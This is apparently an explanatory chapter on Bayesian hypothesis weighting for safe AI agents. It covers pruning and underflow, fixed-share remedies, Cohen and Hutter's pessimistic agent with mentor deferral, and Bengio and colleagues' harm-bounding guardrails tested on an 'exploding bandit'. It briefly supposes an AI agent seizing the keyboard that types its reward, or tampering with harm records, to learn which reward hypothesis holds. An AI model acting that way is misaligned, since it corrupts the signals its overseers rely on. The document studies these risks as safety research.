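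A low starting weight for the true hypothesis need not add much to a predictor's error. According to Cohen and colleagues, if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, bounds on total error tend to grow with the logarithm of 1/w for an agent that averages over all its hypotheses, and with 1/w itself for an agent that uses only the hypothesis with the most weight. For w = 0.001, the natural logarithm of 1/w is about 7, while 1/w is 1,000.

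Their imitator can also raise the true model's weight before it acts, by watching demonstrations and using the resulting posterior as its prior. If half of the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, a single demonstration nearly doubles the true model's weight. If each demonstration contradicts only one of many similar models, the true model's weight hardly rises. Watching plan A would do little to raise H5's weight, but watching somebody else read the gauge would help.

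### Why the true hypothesis keeps some of its weight

An agent that updates correctly is unlikely to lose a true hypothesis, even one that starts with little weight. The proof follows the reciprocal of its weight. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight w and gives the next observation x a probability of P(x). Write M(x) for the probability under the whole mixture, the weighted average over all hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the observation changes w to w × P(x) ÷ M(x), so the reciprocal becomes

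1/w after x = (1/w) × M(x) ÷ P(x)

Because the hypothesis is true, x occurs with probability P(x). To find the expected value, multiply the result for each x by P(x) and add them up. P(x) cancels, which leaves

expected 1/w after the next observation = (1/w) × (the sum of M(x) over the observations that the truth allows)

The mixture's probabilities for all possible observations add up to one, so this sum is at most one. The expected value of 1/w therefore never rises.

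The gauge example illustrates this. Suppose H5 is true and 1/w starts at 1,000. With probability 0.9, the gauge shows red and 1/w falls to 112. Otherwise, 1/w rises to 8,992. The average value of 1/w after the reading is 0.9 × 112 + 0.1 × 8,992 = 1,000, which is its starting value.

Probability theorists call a quantity that never rises in expectation a supermartingale. For one that is never negative, an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 says that the chance of it ever reaching K times its starting value is at most 1/K. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating 1/w as the price of a share. Somebody could buy at the start and sell if the price ever rose K-fold. If that happened with a probability above 1/K, the buyer would make a profit on average, which is impossible when the price never rises in expectation. Setting K = 1/δ gives the bound:

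with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's weight never falls below δ × its prior weight

If H5 is true and starts at 0.001, then with δ = 0.01 there is at least a 99% chance that its weight never falls below 0.00001. This holds however many observations the agent makes and whatever it does, because the expected reciprocal of H5's weight can't rise after any history or action. The guarantee is lost if the agent deletes hypotheses whose weights are still well above 0.00001.

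The bound can't be improved much in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses in which one possible first observation has probability δ under the true hypothesis and probability 1 under its rival. After that, the two make identical predictions. If H5 is true, with a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, there is a 1% chance that the first observation lowers its weight to 0.00001001, and no later observation can raise it.

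The bound assumes that the list of hypotheses is finite or countable, that it includes the true hypothesis with a positive weight, and that the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly, using the probabilities each hypothesis implies. Even when the bound holds, the true hypothesis may never gain weight. Bengio and colleagues prove that its weight approaches one when the observations are independent samples from a fixed source and no two hypotheses are the same distribution, but an agent that chooses its own actions rarely gets data like that. H5's weight could stay near 0.001 for as long as the agent follows plan A.

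False hypotheses don't have this protection, and shouldn't. If H5's weight falls far below 0.00001, either H5 is false, or it is true and an event with a chance of less than 1% has occurred, or there is a mistake in the updating. The last explanation is worth checking because ordinary mistakes can easily push a weight that low.

### How good hypotheses get lost

*The Blessing and the Curse of the Multiplicative Updates* (Warmuth, 2010) describes Bayes' rule as the simplest example of a process also found in evolution, where each species' numbers are multiplied by its survival rate. Warmuth describes how to carry out the rule in a test tube, with each type of RNA strand representing a model. The comparison also suggests how a hypothesis can be lost permanently, since a test tube holds a finite number of strands and selection can't bring back a type once its last strand is gone.

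Computers have a similar limit, because the smallest positive number in standard double-precision arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. If H5 gives each observation a probability of 0.5, the product of those probabilities becomes exactly zero after 1,075 observations. This numerical underflow can leave a hypothesis with a weight of exactly zero even though it never ruled anything out. If every hypothesis's product reaches zero, the update fails because it divides by zero.

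Underflow can also happen early when there are many models. Cohen and colleagues test their imitator on a toy problem in which it uses 531,441 models to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients. Their table of log weights after 1,000 steps implies that the least likely model not yet ruled out had a weight of roughly 10⁻¹³⁶. Single-precision arithmetic, which can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, would have rounded that to zero.

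Pruning has the same effect by design, because it deletes low-weight hypotheses to save computation. Suppose the agent deletes anything below 0.0002. A single green reading takes H5 from 0.001 to 0.00011, and the agent deletes it. Had the agent kept H5, three red readings in a row would then have raised it to about 0.075. Because the remaining weights still add up to one, the agent can detect the loss only indirectly, when all the surviving hypotheses start to predict badly. Leaving a hypothesis out of the kept set is much safer than deleting it, as long as the agent keeps updating its weight. Cohen and Hutter's agent chooses its kept set afresh from the full posterior at every step, so a hypothesis can return. Methods that represent the weights with a limited number of random samples can also lose a hypothesis, because no sample may land on it.

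A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it gave to what the agent observed, and overconfident likelihoods can eliminate a true hypothesis even when the arithmetic is correct. In the travel-agent example, some models imply that a client always wants, say, a restaurant with a Michelin star. One recorded exception permanently rules out such a model. That is right if the records are accurate, but a single typing error would eliminate a true model. If every model instead allows for one wrong entry in a thousand, the same error cuts the true model's weight by a factor of about 330 relative to a rival that gives a star a two-thirds probability. About fifteen correct entries then restore the true model's relative weight. Typical signs of overconfidence are weights that change by orders of magnitude after one observation, and hypotheses whose predictions fail far more often than their probabilities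 imply.

A correct hypothesis can also lose weight because the records are wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis about when harm occurs with one about when the system records harm. While the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value. If the recording fails, or the agent tampers with it, the data fit the second hypothesis better, and the first, which is the one the designers care about, loses weight, perhaps dramatically. They point out that if the agent keeps a sufficiently broad set of hypotheses, the set will probably contain both until the first failure. The agent can then try to avoid tampering, provided the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

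The most deceptive mistake is probably counting evidence twice. Suppose H1 gives each observation a probability of 0.9 and H5 gives it 0.5. H5's weight relative to H1 starts at 0.001 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.0011. After twenty independent observations, it is

0.0011 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 0.000000009

or about 9 in a billion. Now suppose that the twenty records were really two observations, each copied ten times. The correct figure is then

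0.0011 × (0.5 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 0.00034

which is about 39,000 times larger. If H5 is true, two such observations occur in a row one time in four, while twenty independent ones would occur about once in a million. The agent has treated a very ordinary coincidence as almost conclusive evidence against H5.

Treating copied records as independent evidence is an error in the likelihoods. A complete world model that included the copying would give each copy a probability of one, given the original, under every hypothesis, so the copies wouldn't change the likelihood ratio. Real duplication is usually less obvious, for example when several news reports rely on one source or a sensor takes readings faster than the world changes. The best warning sign is that the records predict one another much better than the hypotheses imply.

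### What the remedies cost

An agent can keep underflow from eliminating hypotheses by storing the logarithms of their weights and adding the log of each likelihood, instead of multiplying the weights by the likelihoods. The product 0.5¹⁰⁷⁵ has a base-2 logarithm of −1,075, which any computer can store. To turn the logs back into weights, the agent subtracts the largest log from all of them before exponentiating. Using logs takes slightly more computing and doesn't change the posterior. Extremely small weights still round to zero when the agent converts them, but their logs remain stored, so later evidence can raise them again. Logs can't help a hypothesis that gave an observation a probability of zero, because its log weight is minus infinity.

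If the likelihoods are too confident, the agent can temper them by raising each one to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) explain in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* that Bayes' rule is the case η = 1 of a more general update in which η is a learning rate. With the twenty copied records, η = 0.1 gives exactly the right answer, because the twenty then count as two. Tempering also preserves the bound on the truth's weight, because the expected reciprocal of that weight now involves averages of the form P(x)^(1−η) Q(x)^η, where Q(x) is a rival's probability, and these sum over x to at most one.

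Choosing η is harder. Peter Grünwald's safe Bayes method tries several values on the data and prefers the one under which hypotheses drawn from the tempered posterior would have predicted each next observation best. This can help when the hypotheses are all somewhat wrong, but it takes extra computing time, and a single exponent weakens sound evidence as much as duplicated evidence. If the twenty records had been independent, η = 0.1 would leave H5 with 39,000 times the relative weight it should have. Tempering also slows recovery, because a later observation that favours H5 over H1 by 10 to 1 counts as only about 1.26 to 1.

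Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced a different remedy, for combining forecasters (which they call experts) when the best one changes over time. After each Bayesian update, every hypothesis gives up a fraction s of its weight, and the agent divides the total equally among all n hypotheses:

new weight = (1 − s) × Bayesian weight + s/n

The fixed-share rule guarantees that no weight falls below s/n, where s is the sharing rate and n is the number of hypotheses. With a sharing rate of 0.0001 and five hypotheses, the floor is 0.00002. If each observation favors a hypothesis by 10 to 1, its weight rises from that floor to above one half in about 5 observations. Starting from 9 in a billion, it would take 9.

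The table below compares the remedies on the twenty records. The last column shows how many new observations H5 needs to overtake H1 if each one favours H5 by 10 to 1.

| Update | H5's weight relative to H1 | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, all 20 records | 0.000000009 | 9 |
| Bayes' rule, copies removed | 0.00034 | 4 |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 throughout | 0.00034 | 35 |
| Fixed share, s = 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 5 |

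Under fixed share, H5 settles slightly above the floor because it keeps some of the weight it received in earlier rounds. Removing the copies is clearly the best option if the agent can identify them. Otherwise, fixed share is a reasonable safeguard because the floor holds no matter what is wrong with the likelihoods. However, a hypothesis that gives probability zero to what happens has to start again from the floor.

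*Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes the fixed-share rule as ordinary weighting over sequences of experts, with a special prior that keeps the method fast. In effect, an agent that uses fixed share is a Bayesian who believes that, at each step, the true hypothesis is redrawn at random with probability s. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), a sharing rate of 0 gives the usual Bayesian mixture, and a rate of 1 gives a mixture whose weights never change. An agent that believes the true hypothesis can change should read a weight of 0.00002 for H5 as the probability that H5 is true at this moment, and should also plan for the possibility that H5 becomes true later.

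Sharing at a low rate worsens predictions only slightly. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the world never changes, the bound in Bousquet and Warmuth implies that sharing at s = 0.0001 adds at most about 1 to the total log loss per 10,000 observations. Each change of the best hypothesis adds at most about 10.8 with five hypotheses. Herbster and Warmuth's method stores only one weight per hypothesis and updates each weight in constant time.

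A floor can do much more harm in planning. A floor of 0.00002 on H5's weight lowers plan B's average by only 0.1. With a sharing rate of 0.01, the floor is 0.002, and plan B's average can't exceed 9.91 even if H1 has all the remaining weight, while plan A would score 9.99. The agent would always reject plan B, whatever it learned, so a designer has to consider the size of the possible losses when setting the rate.

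Several variants distribute the shared weight differently:

- *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) returns it in proportion to the prior weights. It also bounds the extra loss relative to any one expert over any stretch of time. This respects the prior, but with s = 0.0001 it would put H5's floor at only one in ten million.
- *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes a projection method, which replaces the weights with the closest set that has no weight below the floor. Hypotheses above the floor keep their relative weights.
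- Bousquet and Warmuth share weight according to earlier posteriors, so that a hypothesis that once did well can return quickly.

Bousquet and Warmuth tested sharing on artificial data with 20,000 experts over 1,400 rounds. The best expert changed every 200 rounds but was always one of the same three. The best expert's average squared error was 0.0075, against 0.083 for the others. Without sharing, the algorithm shifted its weight to the first expert and kept it there, because 200 rounds of evidence take roughly another 200 to cancel, and by then the best expert had changed again. Fixed share recovered after each change, and sharing by past posteriors recovered faster when an earlier expert returned. A version of the latter that stores only the average of past posteriors did about as well as the fullest version, which stores all of them.

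Fixed share can fail when an expert's good periods are too short. In another test, one expert was best for stretches of 200 rounds and a second for stretches of 50. The second expert's weight had too little time to recover, and fixed share did worse than no sharing. The best sharing rate depends on how often the world changes, which the agent seldom knows. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to tune the rate automatically, but the method's memory use grows with the number of experts times the number of rounds.

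All of these tests concern prediction, where each round provides a new check on every expert. Sharing can keep H5 available while the agent follows plan A, but it can't provide the observation needed to distinguish H5 from its neighbours.

### Hypotheses that arrive late

Agents and their designers also think of new hypotheses after the data have started to arrive. The cleanest way to add one is to give it the weight it would have had at the start, then apply Bayes' rule to everything observed so far.

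For example, suppose the agent thinks of H6 after the twenty observations above, this time truly independent. H6 would have had a prior weight of 0.0001, and it gives each observation a probability of 0.95. Its weight relative to H1 is then

(0.0001 ÷ 0.9) × (0.95 ÷ 0.9)²⁰ ≈ 0.00033

The agent must have kept its records to evaluate a new hypothesis against past data, and each evaluation takes time proportional to the length of those records. A summary can replace the records only if it contains everything needed to evaluate the hypothesis.

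Choosing a prior weight honestly is also difficult after seeing the data. Someone who has watched a hundred tosses of a fair coin can invent a hypothesis that predicts every one of them. Its likelihood is 2¹⁰⁰ times that of the fair-coin hypothesis, so any ordinary prior weight would make it the clear favourite. A complexity prior prevents this, because listing a hundred random results takes about a hundred extra bits, which divides the weight by about 2¹⁰⁰. Weights chosen by experts don't prevent it unless the experts can ignore the data they have already seen.

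*Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011) removes the need for old records by extending fixed share to a growing list of hypotheses. Each new hypothesis receives weight through the sharing step and is then reweighted by how well it predicts new data. This takes little compute, but a new hypothesis gets the same starting weight whether the old data would have refuted it or matched its predictions perfectly.

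Re-scoring is therefore better whenever the records exist. But if H6 differs from H1 only in its predictions about plan B, re-scoring it on records of plan A leaves its relative weight at its prior value of 0.00011.

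## Where to cut off the list, and what each cut-off guarantees

An agent that scores each plan by its lowest value under any hypothesis can't consider every hypothesis with positive weight. A complexity prior gives some weight to every world that a program can describe, including worlds where making tea is fatal, so every plan would get a terrible score. The agent therefore needs a rule for choosing its kept set. Researchers have proposed three rules, which can select very different sets from the same weights, but each has a guarantee that follows from the same short argument.

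### Three cut-off rules

The floor rule keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least a fixed number ε. Dearnaley advises keeping anything with a plausibility of at least 0.01%, which is a floor rule with ε = 0.0001.

The other two rules rank the hypotheses from heaviest to lightest. Under the coverage rule, which Cohen and Hutter use, the agent adds hypotheses in that order and stops once their weights total more than β. The relative-weight rule, which Cohen and colleagues introduced for their imitator, keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all heavier ones. For example, H4 has a weight of 0.004, and the first four hypotheses total 0.999, so the agent keeps H4 if α is at most about 0.004.

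The table applies the rules to the running example and scores each plan by its minimum over the kept set.

| Rule and setting | Kept set | Plan A | Plan B | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, β = 0.95 | H1, H2 | 9 | 18 | B |
| Coverage, β = 0.99 | H1 to H3 | 9 | 12 | B |
| Coverage, β = 0.998 | H1 to H4 | 8 | 5 | A |
| Coverage, β = 0.9995 | H1 to H5 | 8 | −5,000 | A |
| Relative weight, α = 0.01 | H1 to H3 | 9 | 12 | B |
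| Relative weight, α = 0.0005 | H1 to H5 | 8 | −5,000 | A |

With coverage of 95% or even 99%, the agent ignores H4 and H5 and picks plan B. The floor rule gives the same results as the relative-weight rule here, with ε in place of α. The two rules nearly always agree when one hypothesis holds most of the weight, because the summed weight is then close to one.

The rules give very different results when no hypothesis has much weight. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, a floor of 0.01 keeps none of them, and the agent has nothing to plan with. The relative-weight rule with α = 0.01 keeps 100, and coverage of 0.99 keeps 991. Which 100 or 991 the agent keeps depends only on how it breaks ties.

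The rules also respond differently when a hypothesis is split. Suppose a designer replaces H5 with ten versions that differ in an irrelevant detail, each with a weight of 0.0001. A floor of 0.0005 and the relative-weight rule with α = 0.0005 now both drop all ten, so the agent avoids plan B only because of H4 rather than because of H5. Coverage of 0.9995 keeps six of the ten, so plan B's minimum stays at −5,000.

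### A long tail of tiny hypotheses

Splitting can go much further than this. Suppose one hypothesis holds 90% of the weight and ten million others share the remaining 10% equally, so that each has a weight of 0.00000001. A floor of 0.0001 and the relative-weight rule with α = 0.0001 both drop all ten million. The agent then plans as though the heaviest hypothesis were certain, although it had assigned a 10% chance to that hypothesis being wrong.

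If plan B is worth 20 under the heaviest hypothesis and −5,000 under each of the ten million low-weight ones, its average over the full list is −482, but its minimum over the kept set is 20. The minimum is meant to be the cautious score, but here it is far less cautious than the average, because the average includes the low-weight hypotheses that the cut-off removed.

Coverage of 0.999 avoids this problem, but the agent then has to evaluate every plan under each of 9.9 million tiny hypotheses. It still leaves out almost 100,000, and the way it breaks ties again determines which ones.

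The floor rule limits the number of hypotheses that the agent keeps, since at most 1/ε of them can have a weight of ε or more. The coverage rule limits the total weight that the agent ignores to less than 1 − β. No rule can keep both numbers small when the weight is spread this thinly. If the ten million hypotheses differ only in details that don't affect the plans, the agent can merge them into one with a weight of 10%, which all three rules would keep, but somebody first has to work out which details don't matter.

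The coverage rule can handle even an infinite list, although the agent can't add up infinitely many weights one by one. Cohen and Hutter give a procedure that goes through the hypotheses in order of prior weight and multiplies each prior weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data. This product can't exceed the prior weight, so once a hypothesis has a product at least as large as the prior weight of the next one in line, nothing further down the list can outrank it. The procedure stops when the hypotheses that have passed this test would hold more than β of the total even if every unchecked hypothesis had predicted the data perfectly.

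### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter build an agent they call pessimistic around the coverage rule. At every step, it forms its kept set and follows the plan whose lowest value across that set is highest. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive number, though its hypotheses may predict zeros. If every plan has a lowest value of zero, the agent asks a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) to choose the action.

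The main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, concerns an event E that hasn't happened yet. Formally, E is a set of situations, each consisting of a history and an action taken after it. "Starting plan B for the first time" is one example. The theorem shows that if β is close enough to 1, E will probably happen only if the mentor, not the agent, takes the action that causes it.

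Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it in advance. The list of hypotheses has to be rich enough instead. It must contain every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, including the true one, and a program must be able to recognise E within slightly tighter limits. Given that, the proof takes five steps:

1. Take the true world and make a copy that behaves identically until E happens, and then pays a reward of zero forever. A program for the copy only has to run the true world's program and check at each step whether E has happened, so it stays within the limits. The copy is therefore on the agent's list, with some positive prior weight.
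2. Until E happens, the copy and the true world give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes. No amount of data can count against the copy without counting equally against the truth.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, by the bound in the previous section. Since the ratio is fixed, the copy's weight then never falls below δ times its own prior weight either, as long as E hasn't happened.
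4. The coverage rule leaves out less than 1 − β of the weight, so the agent keeps any hypothesis that has a weight of at least 1 − β. If δ times the copy's prior weight is that large, the agent keeps the copy at every step before E.
5. Suppose a plan's next action would make E happen. Under the copy, that plan earns nothing from then on, so its lowest value is zero. If some other plan has a positive lowest value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the mentor chooses.

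A plan that leads to E ten steps later can still score well, because it earns reward under the copy in the meantime. The agent may start following such a plan, but it replans at every step, and step 5 applies when the next action would trigger E.

Choosing δ as small as step 4 allows gives the bound:

probability that the agent causes E ≤ (1 − β) ÷ (the copy's prior weight)

If the copy has a prior weight of one in a million and the designer accepts a 1% risk of failure, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.000001, so β must be at least 0.99999999. In the long-tail example, an agent with that β would have to keep all ten million tiny hypotheses.

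The risk that the bound fails doesn't add up over many events. The bound fails only if the truth's weight drops extremely low. Otherwise, the agent keeps the copy for every event at once. With β = 0.99999999, there is a 99% chance that the agent respects every precedent whose copy started with a weight of at least one in a million.

But the prior may give some copies much less than that. A complexity prior gives a copy less weight the longer the description of its event, and the required value of 1 − β shrinks by the same factor. The theorem therefore protects simple precedents much better than complicated ones, and the disasters may be complicated.

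It protects harmless precedents as well as important ones. In one copy, all reward stops once the agent tries a new brand of printer paper, and the data can't count against that copy either until somebody tries the paper. The agent learns that the paper is safe when the mentor uses it and the rewards continue.

### What a mentor-led period changes

The worked figure of 0.99999999 depends on how little weight the copy has when the agent takes over. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor could choose the first N actions. The posterior after those actions then serves as the prior in the theorem, as with the demonstrations for the imitator. By then the truth may have substantial weight.

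Suppose the truth starts with a weight of 0.001 and the copy with a thousandth of that, the one in a million above. If the mentor-led period raises the truth to 0.5, the copy rises with it to 0.0005. For a 1% risk of failure, β now only has to be 0.999995, so the agent can ignore 500 times as much weight as before.

The improvement is limited, because the copy's weight stays at one thousandth of the truth's. Even if the truth ended up with nearly all of the weight, the copy would still have about 0.001, and β would still have to be about 0.99999. If the mentor only follows plan A, the truth may not gain much weight. The mentor also has to avoid E during this period, or there will be no precedent left to respect. Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a mentor may not always be available.

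These values of β are much higher than the one Cohen and Hutter use when they argue informally that the agent would be useful. They imagine an agent with β = 0.99, which they call 99% pessimistic. It should act on any pattern that it can be more than 99% confident of, and they think humans very often overlook such patterns, so the agent could well outperform a human mentor. But with β = 0.99 and a copy that starts at one in a million, the bound on the probability of failure is 10,000, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. At β = 0.99999999, the agent can rely on a pattern only if its confidence in it is about that high. The argument for usefulness and the guarantee of safety therefore apply to very different values of β, at least until the mentor has narrowed the gap.

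### What the precedent theorem leaves open

The event E is something the agent does in a given situation, so the theorem doesn't cover an unlucky result of an ordinary action. A designer worried about an outcome has to define E as the set of actions that make that outcome too likely, and the theorem applies only if a program can recognise those actions quickly enough.

The exception for the mentor also matters more than it seems. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1, and found a simple case where it doesn't. At every step, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5. The agent learns that heads gives more reward, and Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

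Let E be the moment when an outside observer, comparing a fair coin with a slightly biased one, becomes 99% certain that the coin isn't fair. If the mentor made every toss, this would probably never happen. With the agent in charge, it happens with probability 1. The theorem still holds, so if β is very close to 1, the mentor probably makes the toss that finally convinces the observer. The agent can therefore bring E close to happening and leave the last step to the mentor. A designer who trusts the mentor not to cause a catastrophe has to trust the mentor even in situations that the mentor would never have got into alone.

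A corollary covers single actions. As β approaches 1, the agent has a probability approaching zero of ever taking an action that the mentor would have no chance of taking in the same situation. This holds if a program can check quickly enough what the mentor would never do. The coin example is compatible with the corollary because the mentor sometimes chooses heads.

Cohen and Hutter also suggest that pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose people type in the agent's reward at a keyboard. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number typed, and another is that it equals how satisfied those people are. Like the hypotheses about harm and recorded harm in the previous section, the two agree until somebody tampers. An agent that maximises the average across hypotheses might find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard to learn which is right. A pessimistic agent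 that keeps both hypotheses can't assign the seizure a higher value than it has under the second, and the people would presumably not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and say that such reassuring arguments deserve more rigour than worrying ones.

### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues ask only whether to allow a proposed action, not which plan is best. Each hypothesis gives a probability that the action will cause harm, and a guardrail rejects the action if its estimate of that probability exceeds a threshold C. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio says he wants to check each action while the system is running because tests before release are only spot checks. They can reveal problems to fix, but a system that passes them may still be dangerous under conditions they didn't include.

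Suppose in the running example that plan B is certain to cause harm if H5 is true and has a 0.1% chance of causing harm otherwise. The weighted average probability of harm is about 0.2%, so a guardrail that uses the average with C = 1% allows plan B. A guardrail that uses the highest probability over a kept set containing H5 gets 100% and rejects plan B. If the kept set stops at H3, the highest probability is 0.1%, and the guardrail allows plan B.

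Bengio and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in 2025. Its main bound uses the relative-weight rule:

if α < δ × the truth's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability in the kept set

The bound holds for every action at every step, however the agent chose its earlier actions. The proof starts from the same bound as step 3 of the precedent theorem, which here keeps the truth's weight above α with probability at least 1 − δ. Since the summed weight in the relative-weight rule never exceeds one, any hypothesis with weight at least α is kept. The truth is therefore in the kept set, so the highest probability in that set is at least the truth's.

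H5 has a prior weight of 0.001, so if it is true, guaranteeing a 99% chance that it stays in the kept set requires α to be below 0.00001. Setting α to 0.0005 keeps all five hypotheses in the table, but guarantees only a 50% chance that H5 will stay. A single green reading from the gauge is enough to push it out, so checking that the kept set includes H5 today doesn't ensure that it will remain there.

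The same argument works for the other two rules. A floor of ε = 0.00001 or coverage of β = 0.99999 would also keep H5 with a probability of at least 99%. The rules differ in how many other hypotheses the agent has to keep.

### How large the kept set can get

Bengio and colleagues show that the relative-weight rule always keeps a finite number of hypotheses. Write Sₙ for the summed weight of the n heaviest. If the agent keeps the nth hypothesis, that hypothesis holds at least a fraction α of Sₙ, so the hypotheses above it hold at most 1 − α:

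Sₙ₋₁ ≤ (1 − α) × Sₙ

Each hypothesis after the first therefore multiplies the running total by at least 1/(1 − α). The total starts at the weight of the heaviest hypothesis, w₁, and can't exceed one. If the agent keeps N hypotheses, then

w₁ × (1/(1 − α))ᴺ⁻¹ ≤ 1

Taking logarithms gives a limit on N of about 1 + ln(1/w₁)/α. For α = 0.00001 and a heaviest weight w₁ of 0.1, the limit is about 230,000 hypotheses, since ln(10) is about 2.3.

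We can tighten the limit because the weights are in descending order. The lightest hypothesis in the kept set holds at least a fraction α of the set's total weight, and all the others are at least as heavy, so the set contains at most 1/α hypotheses, which is 100,000 here. If the heaviest weight is 0.1, the limit is about 90,000.

This is the same limit as for a floor of 0.00001, and the floor rule never keeps more hypotheses than the relative-weight rule when ε = α. A smaller kept set gives a lower, more accurate estimate of harm, which is a reason to prefer the floor rule. However, the relative-weight rule always keeps at least the heaviest hypothesis. It also uses only ratios of weights, so the agent can apply it without knowing the total over the whole list, which is often the hardest number to compute. The coverage rule doesn't limit the number of hypotheses kept, but it guarantees that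 the agent assigns the kept set a total probability of more than β, which neither of the other rules does.

All three guarantees depend on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, which nobody knows. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that weight, but concede that they have no general advice on how to estimate it. Guessing too high is the dangerous mistake. If the designer assumes 0.001 and chooses α = 0.00001, but the true hypothesis started at one in a million, the bound guarantees nothing. In the long-tail example, the bound would also guarantee nothing if any one of the ten million hypotheses were true, and there is a 10% chance that one of them is.

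### Two weaker bounds

Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't need a kept set. It is the largest product of a hypothesis's weight and the probability of harm it predicts, divided by δ times the truth's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound is at least the true probability of harm. Unfortunately, it can be far greater than one. In the running example, H5's product for plan B is 0.001, and dividing by 0.01 × 0.001 gives a bound of 100.

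Their other result applies when the observations are independent samples from a fixed source. The guardrail finds the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and predicted harm, and uses that hypothesis's own prediction as its estimate. Once there is enough data, the truth is the heaviest hypothesis. Writing T for the truth and K for the hypothesis with the largest product,

weight(T) × harm(K) ≥ weight(K) × harm(K) ≥ weight(T) × harm(T)

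The first step holds because T has the largest weight, and the second because K has the largest product. Dividing by weight(T) shows that K predicts at least as much harm as the truth does.

For plan B, H5's product is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 and H1's is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, so the guardrail narrowly picks H5 and rejects the plan. This rule doesn't require α or an estimate of the true hypothesis's prior weight. But the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent that chooses its own actions doesn't collect independent samples.

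### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on the ten-lever gambling machine from the previous section. Each lever has a ten-bit string that the agent can see. A lever's average payoff is the number of positions in which its string and the machine's hidden string both have a 1, and each payoff includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because every lever's payoff depends on the same hidden string, the agent learns something about the other levers from each pull. It favours levers with high expected payoffs but sometimes pulls others.

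The machine explodes if a payoff exceeds a certain threshold, and the episode ends. They set the threshold to the average payoff of the best lever, averaged over many random machines, so a typical best lever explodes about half the time. The idea is to imitate a situation where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and it also ends if the guardrail rejects every lever. They ran 10,000 episodes with different rejection thresholds C and compared four guardrails:

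- The first takes the highest probability of harm over the kept set under the relative-weight rule.
- The second uses the rule for independent samples, although its assumptions don't hold here.
- The third uses the weighted average over all 1,024 hypotheses.
- The fourth cheats by using the true hidden string.

Even the cheating guardrail prevented deaths only when C was small. C limits only the risk of each action, and that risk accumulates over a long series. At C = 0.1, the agent can pull levers with a 10% chance of exploding, and doing so for 25 steps would give it about a 93% chance of dying. The average also prevented all deaths when C was small. With larger values of C, the agent died often under the average and generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

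The results for the kept set depended strongly on α. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at C = 0.1 the highest values reduced it because so many episodes ended early. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so deaths and reward were both low, even when C was large. The rule for independent samples was about as cautious as this. At intermediate values of α, the kept set performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

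The theoretical guarantee covers only part of this range. Every hidden string has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the truth stays in the kept set with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. For a 99% guarantee, α has to be below about 0.00001. At α = 0.0001 the guarantee is about 90%, and once α exceeds 1/1,024, about 0.001, there is no guarantee.

At the settings that come with a guarantee, the agent often does nothing, and this can happen at the first step of an episode. If α is at most 1/1,024, the agent begins with all 1,024 hypotheses in its kept set, including the one in which the hidden string is all ones. Under that hypothesis, a lever's average payoff is the number of ones in its own string, usually about five. The explosion threshold is about 4.1. At C = 0.1, the guardrail accepts a lever only if it has two ones or fewer. In about 57% of episodes no lever does, so the episode ends before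 the agent has pulled anything. A guardrail that used the average would accept levers with up to four ones, and would reject all ten in only about 1% of episodes. The agent performs reasonably well only at settings that have no guarantee, and there it does no better than it would with the guardrail that uses the average.

Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the estimate from the kept set was at least as high as the true probability of harm, using an agent that pulled levers at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the bound requires. This overall figure is misleading because it came from the less dangerous levers, where an underestimate would have mattered less. On levers with a true probability of harm of 50%, a large α usually led to an underestimate. Tests of this kind of guardrail should therefore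 count errors on dangerous actions separately.

An agent can still act when α is small. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues tested on the travel agent's 531,441 models used the same rule with α = 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the chance of ever dropping the true model is at most about 5 in a billion. The imitator picks each restaurant with the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the travel agent. For one choice, the kept models gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11.

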